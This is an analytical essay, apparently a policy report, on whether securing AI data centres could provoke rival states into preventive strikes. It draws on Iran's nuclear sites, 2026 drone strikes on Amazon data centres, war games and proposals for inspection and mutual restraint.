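Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, but its first wave left Fordow unaffected. Israel didn't have the bombs to destroy the deeply buried plant on its own. The United States joined in on 22 June and struck Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan with 14 heavy earth-penetrating bombs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Because Fordow was so deep, the decision to attack it had fallen to the United States instead of Israel. This may have made an attack less likely for years, but it also meant that any attack would bring a superpower into the war.

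Fordow had been just as deep five years earlier, so hardening alone can't explain the timing. Several other things had changed:

- Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and had more than 400 kilograms of it.
- Talks between the United States and Iran had produced no agreement, and on 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations.
- Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly for the first time in 2024. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah, which lowered both the difficulty and the expected cost of an attack.

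The direct fighting between Iran and Israel in 2024 fits the research closely. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, partly because the two countries had never fought each other directly. That reason no longer applied by 2025.

The hardening of a newer site may still have contributed to Israel's attack. On 12 June Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which diplomats believe is in a tunnel network there, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Israel must have prepared its campaign long before the declaration, so this plant is unlikely to have been the main cause.

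American officials gave very different estimates of the damage. According to Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, a leaked intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, the defence secretary said years, and the Pentagon later settled on one to two years. In October, satellite images showed little rebuilding at the bombed plants. Researchers quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said this proved that enrichment had stopped, but images of the known plants can't rule out work at an unknown one.

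### Pickaxe Mountain and the war of 2026

Iran had also been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, since before the 2025 war. Specialists disagreed about whether Iran sped up this work after the bombing. CSIS compared images from June and September 2025 and saw faster construction, including a security wall around the whole site. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, covered the same months and reported the late stages of work already under way, with no acceleration.

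In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Netanyahu gave the zone of immunity as a reason. In remarks published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), he said Iran was hiding its nuclear and missile programmes under high mountains, and that they would have been immune to any strike "within a few months". President Trump also mentioned a new site protected by granite, according to Fox News' *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*.

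This case is the best evidence that unfinished protection can provoke an attack, because the leaders who started the war gave that protection as a reason. But those leaders had an interest in making the war look urgent, and they had other aims. Netanyahu also wanted to stop Iran's ballistic missiles, and the campaign killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior officials. Stimson Center's *Israel's Strategic Consensus on Iran and Its Risks* describes his long-standing belief that only sustained pressure, ideally with decisive American action, could change Iran's course.

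Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site was not struck in either war, Ynet reported in September. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) explains that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs and planning accurate to within metres. Fear of the site may have helped to start the war, but its depth and the doubt about its contents then helped to protect it. Construction there was busier in 2026 than at any earlier time, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026). The attacks seem to have encouraged more of the digging they were meant to prevent.

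The new site at Pickaxe Mountain may be much harder to destroy than Fordow. America's heaviest bunker-buster reportedly reaches about 60 metres, while the site's halls are at least 100 metres down. British analysts think repeated hits on the same point might be necessary. Bombers could collapse the tunnel entrances instead, but Iran would probably start digging them out almost at once. American specialists had studied Fordow for more than 15 years, but no outsider has published plans of Pickaxe Mountain. After six years of watching the site by satellite, CSIS could neither confirm nor rule out that it held centrifuges.

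Attackers can adapt too. The Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026) reports that Trump said in October the United States might have to strike Pickaxe Mountain. The United States and Iran had announced an agreement to end the war four months earlier.

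Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that by August 2026 officials and nuclear experts judged that the strikes had greatly slowed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. Iran is thought to have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. One assessment places 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, but nobody has confirmed these figures on the ground. In November the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the newer Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors could measure the stockpile before the attacks, so the bombing set the programme back but also left outsiders knowing less about it.

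### What protection did in each case

| Attacker and target | Target's main protection | Effect on attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Secrecy | Helped to prevent it by hiding the plants and the timing |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Distance | Little visible effect; officials thought a strike would gain too little |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A small nuclear arsenal | Probably helped to prevent it |
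| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Air defences only | Weak protection allowed the raid; Iraq then went underground |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Secrecy | Delayed it until Israel found the reactor |
| Stuxnet and Natanz, about 2009 | Buried halls, isolated network | Helped to redirect it from bombs to sabotage |
| Israel and Fordow, 2012 | Depth | Brought threats, but helped to delay an attack |
| Israel, the United States and Fordow, 2025 | Depth | Redirected the attack to a stronger state |
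| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | New tunnels under construction | May have hastened the war; helped to spare the deepest site |

Only the last case gives much support to the idea that states attack because a rival's protection is nearly finished. Protection more often delayed an attack or changed its form. The effect of hardening is also difficult to sum up, as the Fordow rows show. The plant brought threats in 2012, restrained Israel for years, and then gave Israel a reason to seek American help.

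### What weakens the comparison with AI

There are few cases, and Israel accounts for a large share of them. It carried out both peacetime raids that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted, and it began the war of June 2025. A small country that fears destruction by a single bomb may react to a rival's tunnels quite differently from how China would react to a buried American data centre.

Nearly all the states that were attacked were also weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. When the potential target was a nuclear power or a very large state, as in 1949, 1963 and 1969, leaders discussed an attack and decided against it. This makes an attack on American or Chinese AI facilities look less likely than the history of Iraq and Iran alone would suggest.

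The attack argument concerns a trailing state striking the leader, but most of the attackers here were ahead. Israel wanted to remain the only nuclear power in its region, and the United States wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. That fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state defending an AGI monopoly is the likelier attacker. One exception is Egypt, which planned to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Another is the Allies in the Second World War, who feared that Germany was ahead of them. They attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German programme, first with commandos and then with bombers, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its output in 1944. Germany was far from having a bomb, so a mistaken belief about who was ahead was enough to cause the attacks.

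Nuclear programmes also have clearer thresholds than AI. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and how far it has enriched it, and a test explosion is hard to hide. AI has no agreed equivalent. Even with clear measurements, the United States, Israel and Iran have disagreed for decades about what Iran intends, and a state watching a rival's AI would have less evidence of the rival's intentions.

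A programme's most valuable product may also be harder to destroy than the facilities that make it. Iran's enriched uranium fits in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and much of it seems to have survived the bombing of the plants that made it. Model weights are even easier to preserve because they can be copied, so an attacker would have to target the computers that run them.

An attack on AI is more tempting in one respect, because a short delay can matter more. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes of June 2025 set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years, which is modest for a programme that has lasted decades. The gap between American and Chinese AI is small enough that a year's delay to the leading American projects could put China ahead.

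## What do data-centre attacks and war games show about AI?

No government has publicly acknowledged attacking a data centre to stop a rival's AI research. But Iran bombed several data centres in 2026 for other reasons, and those attacks give some idea of how well an AI company's machines would survive one. War games and published proposals are weaker evidence about whether a state would want to attack an AI company's data centres.

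### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain, damaging the site. The attacks weakened buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The Intercept (2026) describes the strikes as the first deliberate military attack on private companies' data centres. Within days AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

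AWS builds each of its regions from several "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that in September AWS gave up on recovering any data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, often using backups.

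AWS's zones within a region are no more than about 100 kilometres apart. This separation protects against most accidents, but an attacker with long-range drones can reach every zone. Spreading an AI project over several buildings in one area would have the same weakness.

Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The US military did use AWS to run some of its AI, including a version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not said whether the strikes affected that use. Iran was therefore objecting to what it believed the computers were doing in the current war, not to what a future AI might do.

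Both sides seem to have treated data centres as targets. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an early strike hit one that handled bank transactions, including most payments to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Later threats and attacks

*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that after the March strikes, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. In April they threatened a longer list of companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Meta, and told employees to leave their workplaces. Days later they threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. The Washington Times linked that threat to possible American bombing of Iran's electricity grid.

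Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of the attack. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so customers would not have noticed an attack.

The danger may be affecting where companies build. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the lasting damage as a test of the Gulf's multibillion-dollar ambitions. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge complex in Abu Dhabi, but had not signed a lease by mid-September. The war could explain the delay, though OpenAI has not given a reason.

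### What the strikes reveal about an attack on AI

The Iranian strikes are mainly evidence about q, the chance in the decision rule that an attack works. A country with no leading AI company put modern data centres out of action for more than six months. Brookings notes that data centres are hard to conceal, and that an attacker can shut down a large cluster by damaging its cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defences are expensive, though Brookings gives no prices, and they might still not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

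An attack on a data centre does not necessarily delay an AI project. AWS's customers could move to other regions because Amazon has data centres around the world. An AI company could restore its model weights from a copy, but it would struggle to replace the computers. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, notes that training can involve more than 100,000 specialised chips working together, and that a single training run may soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. A company that lost its only site of this kind might be unable to train its next model for months, which could be a serious setback when the American lead over China is so short.

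The strikes are poor evidence about the other two terms. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so hitting Amazon added little to the retaliation it could expect. A state at peace with the United States would risk starting a war with such an attack. Iran also had no AI lead to protect and could not catch up by destroying cloud servers in the Gulf, so the strikes don't show whether fear of a rival's AGI can cause an attack.

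Balents sees a similar danger in northern Virginia, where more than 300 data centres are clustered a short drive from the Pentagon. She thinks an enemy prepared to bomb American data centres abroad might also bomb those in the United States. But Iran struck data centres in neighbouring countries that hosted American military bases. Targets in Virginia would be far harder for most states to reach, and an attack on American soil would invite a much stronger response.

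### A plan to rehearse stopping China

Some American analysts now want the government to prepare to decide whether to attack a rival's AI. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what the United States and China would do in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both have it.

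Two of its nine recommendations are that the United States hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others include tracking the resources that go into AGI and talking to China about it.

Stokes included air strikes, which the report's summary does not mention, in a range of possible measures from diplomacy to spying and cyber operations. He discussed the strikes at an online event in early September. According to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He accepted that strikes could lead to full-scale war.

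Stokes wants officials to find out in advance whether an intervention could ever make sense, and an exercise might convince them that it could not. Press coverage often made this sound like a call to attack. The headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) kept the word "consider", but *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) is phrased as an instruction. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

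Preparing for an attack can still be dangerous. Chinese officials who learn that the Pentagon is choosing targets may not care that it is only an exercise. They might fortify or hide their data centres, which American planners could take as a sign that China was secretly planning something.

Stokes mainly worries that China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. The United States would then be attacking to keep its lead. That resembles the case Burdette and Demelash worry about most, in which a leader strikes a rival that is about to catch up.

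Stokes's advice on theft casts the United States, rather than China, as the thief. If American spies could copy a Chinese AGI, the United States would have less reason to bomb the data centres running it. Strong Chinese security would remove the option of copying, just as strong American security might remove it for China. Stokes thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify the copying, but he notes that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for this sort of spying for decades.

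*Superpowers and AGI* also gives a reason not to strike. It says that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength and influence, which might not work. If that is right, a strike would prevent a smaller loss, and a war with a nuclear power would be harder to justify.

### Criticism in Washington and Beijing

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, thinks attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. His objection is strongest for a strike before China has AGI, since the case for that strike would depend entirely on a forecast. The case for a strike after China had AGI would depend less on guesswork, but by then the AI might help China retaliate.

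The best-known Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. As 愛傳媒 reports, Hu wants China to treat any such strike as a declaration of war and to hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also argues for a stronger nuclear arsenal. He says his aim is to deter a war, which in the decision rule means raising C, the attacker's expected cost, rather than lowering q by burying data centres.

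Hu no longer edits the newspaper and doesn't speak for the government. Other Chinese experts stress what the two countries have in common. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that some of AI's dangers cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

### War games about an AI race

War games can show how people reason when they have to choose between attacking, negotiating and racing ahead. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which are among the most relevant, someone playing the president's national security adviser presents participants with a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and they discuss how the United States should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, players who thought the first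 country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Burdette and Demelash reached a similar conclusion by reasoning alone.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a one-day exercise on AI and national security. Participants explored several possible futures instead of playing out one contest between states. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging futures, but describes its findings as preliminary.

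A longer record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races often made the situation less stable. Players reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity was often critical to how the game developed. This suggests players thought about theft and sabotage without being told to. However, the evidence comes from organisers' observations, not a controlled comparison.

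None of these exercises was designed to compare the same race under strong and weak AI security. To measure the effect of security, organisers would need many groups to play the same crisis, with weights that could be stolen in only some of the games. They would also have to vary the protection of data centres separately, because keeping weights secret and hardening data centres may have opposite effects.

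*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the closest such experiment, a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. Teams differed in whether they had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable. Players who feared being hacked did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although some gave commanders more freedom to launch or favoured automating the decision. Players who were confident in their own hacking tools posed the greater danger, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's weapons.

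If AI races work the same way, a rival's confidence that it can disable a data centre may be more dangerous than its fear of falling behind, which would be a reason to harden data centres. But the comparison is loose, because a nuclear crisis lasts days and players know what the weapons can do. In an AI race, a state may fall behind over months or years without knowing whether its rival's project will ever be decisive.

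### Games that nobody plays

Game theory uses mathematical "games" with no human players. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies*, for example, begins with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root finds that both choose sabotage, even though both would be better off cooperating and cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding repeated rounds, sudden breakthroughs in weapons or the chance of a first strike makes the race less stable.

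Cooperation is easier in many repeated games because players can punish cheating in the next round. It still fails in Root's model when the game is repeated, which shows how much depends on the assumed payoffs. If sabotage had greater drawbacks for the attacker, or a lead were less valuable, states might not sabotage each other.

A separate RAND model of whether states speed up AGI development compares the advantage of being first with the dangers of misuse, war and loss of control. Its results suggest states will keep accelerating until they have a way to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Both models show which beliefs lead to which result, but neither is evidence of what leaders want.

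### Why games are weak evidence about governments

The players in a war game usually aren't the people who would make the real decisions. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in Washington, in which the author played a senior Chinese general and congressional staff and China specialists played the other Chinese leaders. Their choices are better evidence of how people in Washington imagine Chinese leaders than of how those leaders would act, even if the players knew a lot about China.

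Nobody dies or loses office because of a bad decision in a war game, so players may be bolder than real leaders, or curious to see what happens if they attack. They could also be more careful, because colleagues are watching. The organisers decide what players know and which actions they can take, and listing sabotage as an option makes it easier to think of.

Only a few groups play each war game, so rare events are easy to miss. Suppose players would attack in 5 per cent of games. Ten games would have a 60 per cent chance of producing no attack (0.95^10), and even 43 would have an 11 per cent chance, so organisers who saw no attack could not conclude that the risk was small. Running more games would reduce this problem, but the players would still differ from heads of government.

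The most important weakness of war games as evidence about an AI race is that players are often told that AGI is coming and matters enormously. Real leaders may disagree with both claims.

### Do China's leaders believe in AGI?

China would have little reason to attack American data centres over AGI if its leaders didn't expect AGI to matter. CNAS looks at Chinese policy in four ways and finds "a messy and still-developing mix" of motives. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the central goal it is for many people in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. Delaney and Mazarr, who write about deterrence, also see more scepticism about AGI in China than in the United States.

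In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many jobs. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more concrete, aiming for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets suggest that the government wants to put AI to use, though public plans wouldn't reveal a secret AGI project.

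Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Company leaders also want to attract investors and staff, so their speeches don't reliably show what the Politburo thinks.

China may also expect AGI to come from a different approach. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes national and local support for robots and other machines that learn by interacting with the world, which Chinese researchers see as a possible path to AGI. The report recommends that the United States watch this work more closely. However, a government might fund robots without believing in AGI, because robots are useful anyway.

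Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that important members of the Biden administration came to think AGI was close and might arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first could gain lasting dominance. These beliefs make a preventive attack look worthwhile. Evidence of them has been easier to find in Washington than in Beijing, which may partly be because American officials talk to reporters more freely.

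Chinese leaders could change their minds about whether the danger is real. Under the decision rule, an attack looks more worthwhile the surer they are of the danger, so a dramatic AI breakthrough could affect the risk of war as much as building a new bunker.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakış, argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. Stronger American security could make catching up look harder. Public discussion of bombing Chinese data centres gives Chinese leaders another reason to take AGI seriously, since it suggests that some Americans think AGI might be worth a war.

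## Can AI be secured without alarming rival states?

To judge whether a state's AI project is dangerous, a rival needs to know roughly how much computing power the project has, what its largest training runs are for, and whether the state can control the resulting model. The rival doesn't need a copy of the model, so the state could disclose all of this and still keep the model's weights secret. But the rival has little reason to believe the state's account unless it can check it, and checking brings foreigners or their equipment close to the files the state most wants to protect.

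### What to show and what to hide

| What a state could show | What a rival would learn | What the state would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | How large a training run could be | Which sites matter most to an attacker |
| Size and purpose of large training runs | Whether they serve customers, science or automated AI research | Hints about methods and plans |
| Results of safety tests | Whether the owner can control the model | How good the model is at hacking and other dangerous work |

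The state would keep its weights, its algorithmic insights and the details of its network defences to itself.

Capacity is the easiest of the three to interpret. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days they could do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the state can account for 3 × 10^26, about 5 × 10^25 remain for a secret training run, and a rival can decide whether that is enough to worry about. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as they did between 2012 and 2023, then in two years the same remainder could do what takes nine times as many operations today, which is more than the state's whole declared capacity. Any agreed limit would therefore have to fall every year.

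Purpose is much harder to show, because the same chips and models have both civilian and military uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI recognisable rather than trying to control AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

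Such standards could help a rival tell a targeting system from a chatbot. They would help less with the project at the centre of the attack argument, which is a model that does AI research on ordinary chips. Its owner may not yet have decided how to use the result. A cartel would also let the leading companies write rules that keep smaller ones out.

Openness can alarm a rival. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a project will do it 200 points of harm. It thinks an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, but that it would suffer 40 points of harm from attacking. The attack would prevent 30 points of harm on average (0.5 × 0.3 × 200), which is less than 40, so the rival holds back. If a safety report then convinces it that the project is certain to do the harm, that figure rises to 100 and the rival attacks. Disclosure therefore protects a state whose project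 is less threatening than its rival believes, but a state whose project is more threatening has good reason to refuse to disclose.

### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. An inspection that combined them might run as follows:

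1. Each state declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors look for anything the state left out. They trace who has held each chip, study documents from companies that supply other data-centre equipment, examine satellite and infrared images, and visit suspicious sites.
3. They compare declared buildings with their plans, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.
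4. Cameras show whether anyone moves the chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment.
5. The chips, or the devices attached to them, record the work the chips do, and the owner states what each job was.
6. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, and the two sides repeat them on computers that both trust. If the results match the record, the owner described those jobs truthfully.
7. Employees who know of a violation can report it, which may expose something the equipment missed.

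Inspectors would need to repeat only a random sample of jobs. If the owner lied about 2 per cent of its jobs, checking 100 of them would catch at least one lie 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^100). Even if each of the six layers had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.7^6), assuming they fail independently. They might not, because a host that bribed the right inspector might defeat several at once.

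A cheating state could split its work across many small clusters of chips. Searching for undeclared buildings would then be less useful, but chip records and whistleblowers could still reveal the project.

### Why inspection needs strong security

Inspectors have to trust monitoring equipment installed in the host's building. A host that wanted to cheat could alter a device, feed it false records or point a camera at decoys. The host also fears spying, because a device that monitors a chip's activity may also be able to read the model's weights, and a rival's engineers may have helped to build it.

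The two sides could design the equipment together and bring more copies than they need. Each would take apart a random sample and let the rest go into use. Nuclear specialists worked on a similar problem, which was how to let inspectors confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. They built prototype detectors that measured the warhead's radiation but displayed only a green or red light.

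An AI inspection could limit its reports in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. If inspectors could send out only 1,000 bits a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 22 million years. But a one-page description of a new training method might take only 24,000 bits, which they could send out in 24 days. Inspection can therefore be fairly safe for weights but risky for algorithmic insights, especially if inspectors can remember what they saw.

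Strong security makes it easier to admit inspectors. A data centre with strict internal partitions and one-way data links can limit inspectors to the equipment they need, while in a poorly protected one they might get near the weights by accident. The computers used to rerun jobs would need the strongest protection, because they would hold parts of both countries' most valuable work.

Some risks would remain even if nobody stole anything. Inspectors would learn the locations of transformers and cooling plants, which would be useful for planning an air strike. The monitoring system could also concentrate power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says designers must guard against this danger. Whoever controlled monitoring devices on most of the world's AI chips would know a great deal about everyone's work, and if the devices could also switch chips off, whoever controlled them could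 shut down a competitor.

### How much of this exists

Satellites, human inspectors and chip sales records already exist, and most data centres have security cameras. The chip features and attached devices that would record work without revealing it are less mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found in 2025 that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested some of them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) had reached a similar view a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They examined ways to verify three example policies and judged that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. They were still hopeful, because letting inspectors into data centres can often replace the missing technology.

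The less the devices can do, the more the inspectors have to see for themselves, and the more they might leak. A first agreement would probably work better if it covered things that outsiders can check without going near the weights, such as the number of chips and the power supply. Those checks would reveal little about what the chips were doing.

### Moving data centres away from cities and bases

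States can also try to reassure rivals without inspections. The MAIM proposal would keep data centres away from cities to limit deaths. Keeping them away from military bases could also make a civilian purpose more believable.

Putting data centres in remote places makes an attack on them less deadly and therefore more tempting. In an earlier example, an air strike gained the attacker 60 points, against an expected loss of 150 from retaliation and escalation. If moving the data centres into a desert cut that loss to 50, the strike would become worthwhile. The sites would also be further from air defences, unless the state built new defences around them. Someone who expects attacks to happen anyway may still prefer remote sites because fewer people would die.

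Building a data centre far from military bases does little to make it look civilian if the armed forces rent computers there, as Iran's stated reason for attacking Amazon's Bahrain site showed. A state that wanted rivals to see its civilian data centres as civilian would have to keep military work out of them, but few governments seem likely to give up commercial computing power in a crisis.

### Sharing benefits and promising restraint

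A leading state could promise to share the benefits of advanced AI or not to use it against its rivals. The objection is that rivals could not be sure it would keep its promise, which is known as the commitment problem.

That objection is right about any promise the leader would have to keep after its advantage has become decisive. A treaty, a law or a presidential speech might make breaking the promise embarrassing, but that is weak protection for a country facing domination. To be believed, the leader has to make a real sacrifice while its rival can still respond.

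In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state expected 560 points from attacking at once and 424 from waiting, so it attacked. The rising state expected 240 points from that war and 576 from peace (0.9 × 640). An immediate transfer of between 136 and 336 points from the rising state to the declining one would leave both better off than fighting. But the declining state already takes all 100 points available in the first year, so the transfer would have to come from another source, and the rising state must be unable to take it back.

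For AI, the leading state might offer its rival compensation in the form of advanced chips, a large data centre on the rival's territory, or the weights of a strong but slightly older model. Each would also make the rival more dangerous. The leader would give up less by offering a subscription to its best model, but it could cancel the subscription, and the rival could distill the model into one of its own.

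The leader could also slow down by accepting yearly limits on training that inspectors could check. These might have the same calming effect as the five-year shift in the earlier example. If the leader broke a limit, its rival would find out while the leader's advantage was still small, so the rival would no longer have to rely on the leader keeping its promise after it had already won.

If Fearon is right that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the leader in AI might never gain the kind of advantage over China that would make its promises worthless. A country without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

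### Avoiding an obvious moment to strike

Even if a state hardens its buildings before making its AI model weights theft-proof, a rival can see the work in progress and decide to act before it is finished. Several small steps might provoke a rival less than one large one.

In the earlier case, hardening cut an attack's chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent. With 60 points at stake, the rival loses 24 points by letting the work finish, but if the work is split into four equal steps, it loses only 6 at each. A rival that values a few more months of information at more than 6 points will wait each time, until an attack is no longer worthwhile. Hardening in steps works poorly against a rival that adds up all the steps in advance. For example, Iran moved its enrichment underground gradually, but Barak still announced a deadline.

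Builders can avoid the problem more completely by protecting a new data centre from the start. The site then has little worth attacking until it is already hard to destroy. This approach suits AI better than it suited nuclear enrichment because companies keep building new data centres and replacing their chips. They would still have to run older sites in the meantime, and those would stay exposed.

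The United States and China could also harden their sites over the same period, so that neither becomes safe from attack while the other is still vulnerable. They would need some agreement on timing. If companies waited for the buildings to be hardened before tightening their secrecy, American model weights would also stay easier to steal for longer.

### Mazarr's proposal and "AGI Rideout"

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

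- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States would show restraint in using its own new capabilities.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about AI in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to trace attacks and notice AI systems escaping control.
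- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would protect its AI sites through concealment, dispersal, hardening and spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He sees promises as a base for further measures and centres the plan on resilience. Because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, he thinks the main danger is a growing series of separate harms from misuse and accidents. If AI instead advanced in one enormous step, the plan would depend heavily on the promises, which are its weakest part.

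Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also puts resilience first and is inspired by the Cold War. It aims to avoid strategic disaster however AGI develops, while keeping as many choices as possible open to later leaders. Its other main element is countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces, which Frelinger and Mueller fear could encourage aggression.

The United States could carry out most of Rideout alone, whereas the first part of Mazarr's plan depends on China making and keeping a promise. Rideout is therefore more practical while relations are bad, but it reassures China less. China might see tools for defeating AI-enabled forces as offensive, particularly if they worked by breaking into Chinese military networks. Mazarr's reassurances could reduce that suspicion, so the two plans would work better together than alone.

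Resilience can conflict with verification, though. Hiding a data centre from missiles also hides it from inspectors, and scattering chips across many small sites makes them harder to count. Thick walls, air defences and spare transformers don't make verification harder. A government that wanted both protection and believable openness would spend on those, and on a moderate number of large, declared, widely separated sites, before it tried concealment.

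### Where American and Chinese talks stand

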